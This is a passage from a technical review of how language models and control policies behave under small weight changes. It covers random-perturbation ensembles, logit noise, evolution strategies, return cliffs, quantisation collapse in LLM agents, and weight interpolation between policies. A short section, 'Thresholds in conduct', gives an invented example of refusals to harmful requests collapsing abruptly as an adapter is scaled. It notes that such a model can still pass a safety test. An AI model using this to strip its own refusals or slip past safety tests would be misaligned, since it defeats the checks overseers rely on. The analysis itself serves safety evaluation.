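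With the full search, the same model rose from 64.8% to 85.0% on Countdown. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, reached 69.0% and 68.5% with the same training compute. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most on this task, rising from 10.8% to 63.6%. But RandOpt combined answers from 50 models, while PPO and GRPO each used one. When Gan and Isola had the PPO and GRPO models each vote over 50 answers, both reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RandOpt did much worse when it used only its best model.

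Training one model on the ensemble's answers can reduce the extra computation that voting requires. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the ensemble. RandOpt failed on a small GPT-2 model and on networks without pretraining.

Gan and Isola also warn that some of the gain comes only from better formatting. They examined RandOpt's answers to 1,319 GSM8K questions, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and a checker that accepted only answers in the required format. The ensemble scored 86.7%. It corrected a wrong answer on 12.3% of the questions. On another 19.0%, the original model had already found the right number but presented it in the wrong format, so formatting accounted for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers.

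### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then tested how much of the network needed noise. Adding noise to only one of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's repeated blocks of layers recovered much of the gain on Countdown. Adding it to just one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the full Countdown gain.

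Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and altered the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They added a random number to the logit of each token in the vocabulary and always chose the token with the highest total. Each candidate kept its own set of random numbers for every step of every answer, so it consistently favoured tokens with positive numbers and avoided those with negative ones. As in RandOpt, they selected 50 candidates using 200 examples and took a vote.

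On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights gave 74.7% in the same setting, also with 1,000 candidates. The weight-noise results in the table come from a larger search of 5,000 candidates. "Vote only" means sampling 50 answers from the original model, without selecting any candidates, and "averaged weights" is the single network made by averaging 50 selected models. OlympiadBench is a harder set of mathematics problems. All figures are accuracies in percent.

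| Task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Vote only | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |

The 6.6-point advantage of logit noise on MATH-500 mostly disappears when weight noise gets the larger search. Dufour and colleagues also repeated the comparison with Gan and Isola's code, using 5,000 candidates for both methods. They found no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three. The evidence therefore suggests that the two methods perform about equally well.

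The stronger challenge to RandOpt comes from the results of voting alone. On Countdown, voting over the original model's answers did as well as searching through 5,000 random moves. Gan and Isola reported only 66.8% for majority voting with the same model, so RandOpt's apparent advantage came largely from comparison with a weak baseline.

Selection still helps when the original model is less reliable. With a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion weights, voting alone reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4%. Selection can work because each candidate has the same weight noise on new questions as it had on the selection examples. Ordinary sampling draws new randomness every time, so a good result on one set of questions doesn't identify anything that can be reused on another.

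These results show that the gains don't require random moves in weight space. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out useful structure in the surrounding weight space. Their language experiments also only went up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities in a model with 32 billion.

Weight noise may also be useful during training. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) added learned amounts of noise to a model's weights while it generated practice answers. Weight noise can change how the model ranks tokens, while raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely without changing their ranking. Their best variant beat standard GRPO by an average of 1.1 and 1.5 points across six mathematics tests, for two models with 7 billion weights each. The smaller gain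 is about 1.5 standard errors, and the methods used different optimisers, so noise may not explain all of the difference.

### How linear are the effects?

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between weight noise and logit noise with a first-order approximation, in which any small move in the weights shifts the logits in proportion to σ. Unlike random numbers added directly to the logits, this shift depends on the text.

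They tested the prediction on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with fixed texts from Countdown. They looked only at positions where the noise changed the model's preferred next token, and counted how often the first-order prediction gave the same new token.

| Noise scale σ | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The first-order prediction works well at σ = 0.001, the scale Gan and Isola use in most of their experiments. RandOpt also uses 0.002 and 0.003, where the prediction is less reliable. They measured solution density at 0.005, where the prediction would miss more than half of the changed tokens if the Qwen2.5 models behave like this one. A linear explanation of RandOpt therefore may not explain the density results.

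The test also fixes the preceding text, so it doesn't measure how a changed token affects the rest of an answer. Nearly linear logits therefore don't guarantee that accuracy changes linearly.

Averaging the weights of the selected models gives a direct test of whether the score is linear. If it is, model i scores s(θ) + σ(g·εᵢ). The average of K models has the weights θ + (σ/K)Σεᵢ, so its score is

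s(θ) + (σ/K) Σ g·εᵢ

which is exactly the mean of the K individual scores. Curvature breaks this equality. Averaging K independent moves divides the squared length of the move by about K, and the curvature term shrinks by the same factor. With 50 models, the average network therefore keeps the slope's contribution but loses about 98% of the curvature's.

The individual scores must come from new questions. The best single model on Countdown gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones.

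On 200 new Countdown questions, pairs of selected models averaged 69.7%, 2.0 points above the original model's 67.7%. In the main comparison, the averaged network gained 1.8 points, from 66.6% to 68.4%. These similar gains fit the linear prediction, although they come from different sets of questions.

But randomly chosen models averaged 69.4% on the same 200 questions, a gain of 1.7 points. If the score were linear, random moves would produce no gain on average, because their slope terms cancel. If the 1.7 points come from curvature, selection adds only 0.3 points through the slope, and the averaged network should gain about 0.3 points in total. 200 questions are too few to distinguish this explanation from the linear one.

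The result also depends on how the researchers built the averaged network. They combined 50 models chosen from 1,000 but don't report whether they rescaled the average. They did preserve the norm in a separate test on pairs of models. Rescaling the average of 50 moves to the original length of a single move would multiply it by about 7. The linear prediction for Countdown would then be a gain of about 14 points, which the observed gain of 1.8 would clearly contradict.

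On MATH-500, the averaged network scored 62.0% and the original scored 63.3%, a difference of four questions out of 300. Without the individual models' scores on new questions, we can't calculate a linear prediction to compare with the averaged network's score.

Dufour and colleagues take the averaged network's poor results as evidence against a coherent region of experts. But plain averaging would give much the same result if the score were linear in the weights, because the selected models are barely better than the original. The large gains come from voting on answers, which can correct many individual errors. Suppose each of 50 models answers a question correctly with probability 0.4, and no particular wrong answer has a probability above 0.1. The right answer then gets about 20 votes and each wrong one gets about 5 or fewer, so the ensemble is very likely to be right even though most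 of its members are wrong.

### Which behaviours random moves can reach

If random moves find experts, they should find them more easily for behaviours that tolerate a wide range of changes. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this on 18 language models and nine behaviours, such as answering in French, using bullet points, copying the input and applying a letter cipher.

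For each behaviour, they trained a shift, which consists of one constant vector per layer. They added these vectors to the model's internal signals for every input, then varied the shift's length and rotated it. They measured the width of the region as the share of tested combinations of length and angle that kept at least half of the trained gain. Typically, at least half of the gain remained between 0.61 and 1.86 times the trained length, or up to a rotation of 50°.

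A separate search tried 300 random moves in the weights at each of several noise scales, kept the 20 best and tested these on new examples. To count as an expert, a changed model had to gain at least 0.10 over the original and still write fluently. The search found experts in 12 of the 18 models on GSM8K, but for only 12 of the 162 model-behaviour pairs across the nine behaviours, so dense thickets of experts are far from universal.

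Those 12 combinations came from eight models. Across their 72 model–behaviour pairs, the rank correlation between region width and the share of experts was 0.43 (Spearman's measure, where 1 means identical rankings). Across all 162 pairs it was 0.27. The search found experts for 17% of the pairs in the quarter with the widest regions and for none in the quarter with the narrowest.

This is indirect evidence for a link between width and chance discovery, because Gröger and colleagues measured width by changing internal signals, while the search changed weights. The trained shift also tended to produce behaviours with wider regions more strongly, so an easy behaviour could have both a wide region and more experts without the width causing there to be more experts.

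### From scored random moves to a direction

Evolution strategies use random moves to find an update for the weights without computing a gradient directly. In the version that *DART-ES* (2026) describes, each training step makes N random moves, scores each resulting model and updates the weights to

θ + (η/N) Σ R̂ᵢεᵢ

where η sets the size of the update and R̂ᵢ is the normalised score of move i. Moves with above-average scores pull the weights towards them, and those with below-average scores push the weights away. If the score is linear, the average of score times noise is proportional to its gradient, because the noise in different weights is independent and cancels out. With 30 moves in a model of 8 billion weights, though, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(30/8,000,000,000), or 0.00006.

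The method can still work well. In Gan and Isola's comparison, evolution strategies with 30 moves per step raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 60.3% on Countdown, while PPO and GRPO left it at about 10%. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) argues that at this scale the method works by moving towards good candidates, since it tries too few candidates to estimate the gradient accurately. *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that the part of each update at right angles to the useful direction accumulates as a random walk. This drift would be harmless if the score were perfectly linear, but with curvature it can eventually outweigh the gains.

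## When a small move changes a policy abruptly

A policy's actions affect the situations it encounters next, so a tiny change in the weights can alter a whole run. A classifier's answer on one image doesn't affect the next image, so if a move in weight space changes its answers on 0.1% of the test images, its accuracy changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose that a move changes each action of a policy with probability p = 0.1%, independently at each step. A run of 1,000 actions stays the same with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so it differs somewhere with probability 63%. If a language model writes 10,000 tokens and each token is an action, the probability that its output differs somewhere is 99.995%.

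The cost depends on what happens after the first difference. Take a walking robot that earns one point for every step it stays upright, up to 1,000. If each changed action costs one point and the robot then carries on as before, its average return is 999. If each changed action makes it fall, and a fall ends the run, the average is

0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 632

At p = 1%, the two averages are 990 and 99. Both fall smoothly as p rises, so the average return can drop steeply without jumping. A single run's return does jump if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, because the robot either falls or doesn't. Averaging over many starting positions usually smooths out these jumps, just as a large test set smooths accuracy.

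### When differences heal and when they compound

Let e be the difference between the states that the original and the changed policy have reached. Suppose that the changed weights add a new difference δ at every step, and that the system multiplies the existing difference by λ:

e_next = λe + δ

With δ = 0.001 and λ = 0.95, the system corrects a little of the difference at each step, and e never exceeds 0.02. With λ = 1.05, e reaches 2.6 after 100 steps and 346 after 200.

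In this model e stays exactly proportional to δ even as e grows, so a first-order prediction works until the robot reaches a physical limit. If the robot falls once e reaches 0.5, δ must stay below about 0.0002 for a run of 100 steps and below about 0.0000014 for a run of 200 steps. When differences compound, the usable step length in weight space shrinks exponentially with the length of the run.

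Feedback often lets a policy recover from small deviations, such as a stumble. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares trained policies, which react to the current state, with fixed sequences of motor commands, which continue regardless of it. The comparison covers four simulated bodies and runs of 1 to 20 seconds. The return formed a single, almost round peak around the policies. Around the fixed sequences, it had more separate peaks or more noise as the sequences got longer.

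But feedback also lets one changed action affect every later one. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that this makes the return harder to optimise when a run has thousands of steps. Ending a run as soon as the robot falls, a common way to save computation, adds more discontinuities.

There is a guarantee against compounding, but it weakens quickly as runs get longer. One can predict the new policy's return by assuming that it visits the same states as the old one and changes only the actions taken there. A theorem by Schulman and colleagues (2015) limits how far the true return can fall below this prediction, to at most

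4γAp² / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, p is now the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state (their total variation distance), and A is the most that one action can change the expected return. Suppose each step earns at most one point and a single action can lose everything. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1%, the highest possible return is 100 and the limit is about 4 points. With γ = 0.999 and the same p, the limit is about 4,000 points, which exceeds the highest possible return of 1,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

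### Cliffs in control tasks

The main experiments on return in control tasks are several years old and used small networks. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped how return varies in weight space around policies trained with PPO in 27 environments: simple balancing tasks, simulated robots and 12 Atari games. They moved each policy in two random directions, scaled to match the size of the weights in each part of the network. To reduce noise, they ran the policy for at least 200,000 steps at every point on the map, and for 1 or 2 million steps in Atari games with rare rewards.

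Easy tasks tended to have broad areas of high return. Where rewards were rare, the maps were often flat in some places and very noisy in others. A slope measured on a flat part predicts no change, even if there is a large gain or loss a little further out. For four of the environments, the researchers trained 18 separate agents and got very similar maps each time, so these shapes don't depend on one unusual run.

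They then used a million steps to estimate the policy gradient, the direction that training follows to raise the return, and moved the policies along it. In many environments they found cliffs, where the return stayed constant or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had one, as did several checkpoints of the four-legged Ant. The return often changed much faster along the gradient than in random directions.

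Part of the reason is that a random move goes only a short way in any one direction chosen in advance. In a network with 10,000 weights, if a cliff lies 0.1 away along the gradient, a random move would need a length of about 10 to get that far in the same direction. Tests with random noise can therefore understate the risk of a move chosen to change a policy's behaviour.

Gradients may also point in unusually curved directions. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) studies PPO and another algorithm, SAC, on 12 simulated tasks. It reports that a few directions have far higher curvature than the rest, and that the gradients lie mostly within them. The paper measures the curvature of the training loss rather than the return, so it supports this explanation of cliffs in the return only indirectly.

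How steep a cliff looks depends on the scale of the plot, since a large enough step makes any peak look like a cliff. Sullivan and colleagues therefore scaled all gradient directions to the same length, but they still had to identify cliffs by a rule of thumb. To show that cliffs affect training, they compared two algorithms. Updates from A2C, an older policy-gradient method, often crossed cliffs into regions of low return, while PPO, which limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability, avoided them.

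### A smooth imitation loss and an erratic return

A policy can also fail without a visible change in the loss used to train it. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate an expert policy on five simulated robots. The imitation loss measures how far the network's actions are from the expert's in states the expert visited, but it doesn't measure where the network's own actions lead.

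The researchers made the task as easy as they could. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, the network was large enough to represent the expert, and the training data contained 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the imitation loss fell smoothly during training while the return rose and fell sharply, even from one weight update to the next.

To examine one neighbourhood, they took a checkpoint with a good return and computed two gradients of the imitation loss, each from a separate random batch. They moved the weights in small steps along both gradients and ran the policy 20 times at each point. The imitation loss was nearly linear in this region, but the return varied erratically between neighbouring points. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) call such an area a "noisy neighbourhood" in the title of their own study of return in control tasks.

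The imitation loss was locally linear but the return was not, at the same weights and along the same directions. The slope of the imitation loss would have predicted that loss well, but not the swings in return. These swings persisted even when the network received new expert runs at every training step, and changing the network's size or architecture or adding standard regularisation didn't stop them. Lower learning rates and larger batches did reduce them, which suggests that noise in the updates caused the swings and that the feedback between robot and policy amplified it.

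### Language-model agents under changed weights

Researchers have recently found similar fragility in language models that act over many steps. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on two tasks. In WebShop, the agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, it has up to 50 steps to finish a chore.

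They then reduced the precision of the weights, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. This is quantisation, and it moves the network to a nearby point in weight space by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. In the scheme they used, each group of 128 weights has evenly spaced values with a gap of

gap = w_max / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where w_max is the size of the group's largest weight and b is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.1, the gap is 0.0008 at 8 bits, 0.0032 at 6 bits and 0.0143 at 4 bits. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Robust" refers to a training method, described below, that adds noise to the network.

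| Precision | WebShop, standard | WebShop, robust | ALFWorld, standard | ALFWorld, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (original) | 57.0 | 60.0 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| 8-bit | 56.7 | 60.1 | 88.4 | 91.2 |
| 6-bit | 45.2 | 55.7 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| 4-bit | 9.6 | 8.2 | 47.8 | 48.1 |

Rounding errors grow about fourfold when precision drops from 8 to 6 bits, and about fourfold again from 6 to 4. On ALFWorld, the standard agent loses less than 2 points from 8 to 6 bits, but 39 points from 6 to 4. A straight line fitted to the results at 16, 8 and 6 bits would not have predicted this collapse.

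WebShop runs are shorter than ALFWorld runs, yet the WebShop agent lost a larger share of its success, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine fragility. The ALFWorld agent may have lost a smaller share because it had more time to undo mistakes, but the study doesn't test this.

The kind of change also mattered more than the amount. Removing 20% of the internal channels in the feed-forward layers cut the WebShop success rate from 57.0% to 2.3%. Removing 20% of the individual weights in the same layers, with a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, left the success rate at 56.3%.

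Wang, Li and colleagues contrast these collapses with earlier reports that language models tolerate pruning and quantisation well on single-turn tasks. But they didn't test the same 1.5-billion-weight model on single-turn tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of acting over many steps from the effects of model size and training.

In some example runs, one wrong action became a loop. The original WebShop agent bought a black blouse in five steps. At 6 bits, the agent found the same blouse and chose the right colour and size, but clicked the size again instead of the purchase button. The page didn't change, and the agent repeated the click until it ran out of steps. In an ALFWorld run with 1% of the channels removed, the agent put a CD in a safe as instructed, then kept taking it out again. These runs show one way differences can compound, but not how often this happens.

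### Thresholds in conduct

In another ALFWorld run, the agent named a valid action but left out the tags the simulator requires, so nothing happened. A small change in a model's outputs can also determine whether it refuses a harmful request. Suppose it refuses whenever the first word of a refusal scores higher than the first word of an answer, and call the difference between the two scores the margin.

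In this invented example, we scale up an adapter, a small set of added weights, by a factor α, and the average margin over many harmful requests falls linearly as 4 − 2α. The margins on individual requests are normally distributed around that average. The table shows the share of requests refused for a narrow distribution (standard deviation 0.5) and a wide one (standard deviation 2).

| α | Average margin | Refused, narrow | Refused, wide |
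|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | −1 | 2% | 31% |
| 3 | −2 | 0% | 16% |

With the narrow distribution, refusals hold almost completely up to α = 1.5 and have nearly vanished by α = 2.5, although the margin changes at a constant rate. By α = 1 the margin has already halved, and extending the line through its values at α = 0 and α = 1 correctly predicts the collapse at α = 2. Counting refusals at the same two points would suggest that the adapter is harmless.

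*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) describes a similar pattern in real language models, where safety holds within a region around the aligned weights and then falls steeply. The thresholds in the example are one way to get such a region. They also explain why a model can pass the same safety test before and after a move but be much closer to failing it afterward.

### How wide the region of good performance is

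In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues measured the width of such regions for policies. They added random noise to each layer, with a length that was a fraction ε of the length of the layer's weights. The neighbourhood width is the ε at which half of the changed policies no longer solve the task. A policy solves the task if it reaches at least half of the best method's average return, on a scale where an untrained network scores zero.

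Evolution strategies update the weights by scoring random moves. Across 13 settings with simple control tasks and grid mazes, they found neighbourhoods typically 3.9 times as wide as PPO's. Other choices of threshold gave ratios from 2.2 to 5.7. This fits how the method works, because it raises the average return of many perturbed copies of the policy, and that average is low around a narrow peak surrounded by failures.

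The networks in these settings had fewer than 8,000 weights. The advantage disappeared on Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that needed a network of 1.1 million weights. With random moves at the noise level that evolution strategies used in training, a typical evolution strategies policy that had solved its level stopped solving it after 6% of moves, compared with 7% for PPO. The tasks also differed, so network size may not be the reason.

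Random noise could underestimate how far a PPO policy can move before it loses a task, if training moves the policy in safer directions. To check this, Nisioti and colleagues moved each policy along the change it made while learning the next task, and along random directions of the same size. The PPO policies lost the old task at the same distance in both cases. The cliffs in *Cliff Diving* lay along the gradient for the task at hand, whereas this path led towards a different task, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Neither result shows how far a policy can move in other directions, so a planned move needs its own test.

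### Finding an abrupt change

The average return can hide the start of a collapse. If every run first earns 1,000 points, and a move then makes 10% of runs end early with 100, the average falls by only 9%, to 910, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 270. Recording the share of failed runs and their length therefore helps, as does comparing the standard deviation with that of the original policy. In some Atari games with rare rewards, the standard deviation exceeded the average return anyway, so a large standard deviation alone isn't a sign of trouble.

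Detecting rare failures also takes more runs than many studies use. If 5% of runs fail, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no failures, and still a 5% chance with 60 runs. By using the same starting states and random numbers at every α, researchers can find the first action that differs and check whether the run recovers. For language-model agents, repeated actions and badly formed commands are worth counting separately.

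If the score drops between two neighbouring values of α, one can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the drop and repeat. Starting from a gap of 0.1, seven halvings locate the drop to within 0.0008. This works if there is only one drop. On a jagged stretch like the one around the Walker2d policy, it would find only one of many drops, and finding the rest takes a dense grid. To check whether a curve is jagged, one can halve the spacing of the whole grid. The differences between neighbouring points roughly halve on a smooth curve but stay about as large on a jagged one. They also stay large if the measurements are too noisy, so each point needs enough runs to distinguish jaggedness from noise.

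Results can vary between separately trained policies in ways that repeated runs of one policy don't reveal. At 6 bits, the standard WebShop agents had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across three training runs, compared with 4.4 points before quantisation. Testing only one of these agents could have made 6-bit weights look either nearly harmless or very damaging.

### Averaging checkpoints and training with noise

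Averaging the weights of successive checkpoints was the most effective remedy that Block and colleagues found for the swings in return. They used an exponential moving average, which updates a second copy of the weights after each training step:

θ_avg ← βθ_avg + (1 − β)θ

If the noise in successive weights were independent, averaging would multiply its standard deviation by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), or about 0.07 for β = 0.99. In real training, much of the noise carries over from one update to the next, so the reduction is smaller. Averaging still stabilised the return across tasks and architectures, and it didn't slow training, whereas lower learning rates and larger batches did. A preliminary study of text generation also found benefits.

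The method works only if the checkpoints are close enough together to be averaged. Nisioti and colleagues found that averaging can fail in a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates a population of policies. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the best policy in the population reached the goal. But in half of the experiments, the network with the population's average weights got the lowest possible score, because the policies had spread over several solutions.

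The robust agents in the quantisation table come from a method called SPrPO, which multiplies the signals in the feed-forward layers by random factors during reinforcement learning. The same factors applied to the next weight matrix would have the same effect, so this amounts to training with weight noise. The noise on each channel has the standard deviation

σ = ρm / √S

where ρ sets the overall level, S measures how sensitive the training objective is to that channel, and m is the squared length of the gradient, which stands in for the expected improvement. Sensitive channels thus receive less noise. This matters, because giving every channel the same noise lowered WebShop success with the original weights to 48.8%, compared with 60.0% for the full method.

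SPrPO widened the region of weight space in which the agent works, but performance still dropped abruptly outside it. On WebShop, the SPrPO agent retained 93% of its success at 6 bits, compared with 79% for the standard agent, but both collapsed at 4 bits. Each SPrPO training step also took 67% to 78% longer. Training against worst-case noise gave the best 4-bit result on ALFWorld, at 59.6%, and the worst on WebShop, at 2.2%, so robustness on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another.

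The accompanying theory defines robustness more weakly than a developer would want. Under its definition, a policy is robust if its return after a perturbation rarely falls far below the average return of the perturbed policies. A policy that fails under every perturbation would qualify, because its returns would all be equally bad. A more useful requirement for someone planning a move in weight space is that the return after a perturbation rarely falls far below the original policy's return.

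## Interpolating between policies to set a trade-off

Moving from one trained policy toward another can be worthwhile even if it lowers one score, as long as it raises another. For instance, one language model may solve harder problems while another gives shorter answers. Interpolating between their weights produces a range of compromises without further training, and the step coefficient α sets the balance.

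### Choosing a point on the line

1. Choose two policies with a common ancestor, so that a barrier between them is unlikely. As far as possible, they should differ only in the property to be traded.
2. Build a model at each of several values of α and measure both objectives on the same questions.
3. Plot one score against the other and discard every model that another model beats on both. The models that remain form the Pareto front.
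4. Train at least one policy directly on a mixture of the two objectives and add it to the plot.
5. Choose α on one set of questions and report the scores on another.

A simpler alternative is to send a random share of the questions to each of the original models, which can give any weighted average of their scores. Interpolation is therefore only worthwhile if its curve lies above the straight line between the two models on the plot.

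### When the line contains the best compromise

Suppose a policy has two weights, x and y, and the losses for its two objectives are

L_A = 4(x − 1)² + y²

L_B = x² + 4(y − 1)²

Training on A alone leads to (1, 0), and training on B alone leads to (0, 1). At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), both losses are 1.25. Training on the mean of the two losses leads to (0.8, 0.8), where both losses are 0.8. This point is off the line, and no point on the line has both losses that low. At α = 0.4, L_A is also 0.8, but L_B is 1.8.

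Objective A depends mostly on x, and B mostly on y. The best compromise therefore keeps x close to A's value and y close to B's, whereas interpolation moves both weights by the same fraction. For quadratic losses with Hessians H_A and H_B, the best weights when B counts for a share w are

θ* = [(1 − w)H_A + wH_B]⁻¹ [(1 − w)H_A θ_A + wH_B θ_B]

If the Hessians are equal, the best point lies on the line at α = w. If H_B is k times H_A, the best point is still on the line, but at α = wk/(1 − w + wk). With k = 4 and equal weights (w = 0.5), α is 0.8. The desired balance between objectives therefore doesn't determine α by itself, so the procedure needs a sweep over α.

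Separate coefficients for the two weights, 0.2 for x and 0.8 for y, would reach the best compromise exactly. *GRIP* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It gives each module its own interpolation ratio between the two original models and uses a reward to train only these ratios.

For policies, there is a case in which plain interpolation gives exactly the right answer. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy π₀. The best policy for a reward R_A is then proportional to π₀ exp(R_A/β). If the logits change linearly between the policies for R_A and R_B, the interpolated policy is proportional to

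π_A^(1−α) π_B^α ∝ π₀ exp([(1 − α)R_A + αR_B]/β)

which is the best policy for the mixed reward.

Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for three answers. Reward A gives them 1, 0 and 0.8, reward B gives them 0, 1 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. A policy trained on either reward alone chooses the third answer, which scores well on both, only 27% of the time. The midpoint of the two policies chooses it 69% of the time, while picking one of the two at random would still choose it 27% of the time.

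The result is only approximate for long texts, because a language model normalises its probabilities at every token rather than over whole answers. It also holds only if training has found the best policy for each reward and the logits change linearly along the whole line between the policies' weights.

### From model soups to WARP

Researchers first used such lines to improve fine-tuned models. WiSE-FT interpolates between a fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it started from. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model to improve accuracy.

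The line between the starting and fine-tuned weights can also show whether fine-tuning moved a model further than its gains on the target task required. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) uses it this way. If a point partway along has most of those gains and has kept more general ability, the rest of the move reduced general ability for little further gain on the target task.

Rewarded soups (2023) extended weight averaging to policies trained on different rewards. Interpolating between these policies traces a Pareto front, so a developer can choose the balance between rewards after training. WARM (2024) averages the weights of reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a policy's answers.

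Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used weight averaging to trade reward against staying close to the starting model. A policy that moves too far may lose abilities from pretraining or exploit flaws in the reward model. WARP repeats three stages:

1. Train several policies separately from the same start. A KL penalty ties each one to a moving average of its own weights, which takes in 1% of the current weights at every step. Because the average follows the policy, the penalty gradually loosens its hold.
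2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation of their task vectors.
3. Interpolate between the start and the merged policy, and use a point on this line as the start of the next round.

For two task vectors v₁ and v₂ at an angle Ω, spherical interpolation gives

[sin((1 − t)Ω) v₁ + sin(tΩ) v₂] / sin Ω

where t goes from 0 to 1. If the vectors are equally long, the midpoint keeps their full length, so this kind of merging avoids the shrinkage that plain averaging causes.

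The Taylor expansion suggests why the third stage gives useful compromises. Near the start, the reward rises in proportion to the step size, but the KL divergence rises with the square of the step size because its minimum, zero, is at the start. Halving the step therefore keeps about half the gain in reward and reduces the divergence to about a quarter.

In tests on Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, WARP achieved higher reward than ordinary reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, and further rounds improved the trade-off. But each round requires several training runs, so a fair comparison requires giving the ordinary method the same total compute.

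### Between direct answers and long reasoning

Much of the recent work interpolates between an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Thinking model from the same family, which writes out long reasoning first. The weights of these models can be unusually far apart. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the models in two Qwen3 pairs as a percentage of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector. It was 7.9% for the pair with 4 billion weights and 3.8% for the pair with 30 billion, compared with about 0.6% for two earlier successful merges of other models. They still found no collapse anywhere on either line.

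*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested the 4-billion-weight pair on five sets of mathematics problems. The table shows results for the easiest set, GSM8K, and one of the hardest, AIME 2025, which has 30 competition problems. "Tokens" is the average length of an answer, and "thinking" is the share of answers with an explicit reasoning section.

| α | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K thinking (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | AIME thinking (%) |
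|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 94.3 | 349 | 0 | 49.2 | 8,384 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 94.0 | 383 | 0 | 51.7 | 9,280 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 95.1 | 1,084 | 83 | 65.8 | 10,533 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 95.4 | 1,222 | 100 | 75.0 | 16,086 | 98 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 95.5 | 1,510 | 100 | 71.7 | 21,340 | 100 |

On AIME, the midpoint is far more accurate than dividing the questions at random between the Instruct and Thinking models. Sending 17% of them to the Thinking model would use the same number of tokens as the midpoint but reach only about 53% accuracy. On GSM8K, a random division with the same token use as the midpoint would match its accuracy of 95.1%, so interpolation has no advantage there.

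At α = 0.7, the merged model beats the Thinking model on AIME while using a quarter fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is clear, but the gain in accuracy is only 8 of 240 sampled answers. Lan and colleagues also found merged models that were more accurate and more concise than the Thinking model, at α = 0.8 for the smaller pair and 0.7 for the larger. However, in *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, an interpolation of the smaller pair scored 20.0%, between the Instruct model's 13.5% and the Thinking model's 22.0%.

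The share of AIME answers with explicit reasoning jumps from 0% at α = 0.3 to 98% at α = 0.7, although Yang and colleagues describe the trade-off as smooth and monotonic. The model's internal signals at the start of its reasoning shift gradually with α. This combination fits a threshold at which a gradual shift in the logits changes which token the model writes.

Accuracy can also rise steeply over a short stretch of the line. Lan and colleagues found that changes were slow at low α and typically fastest between 0.6 and 0.7. They measured this stretch in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. With the larger pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on the harder AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, the hardest test, substantial improvement began only around 0.69. A developer should therefore choose α on questions about as hard as those the model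 will face, testing closely spaced values where scores change quickly.

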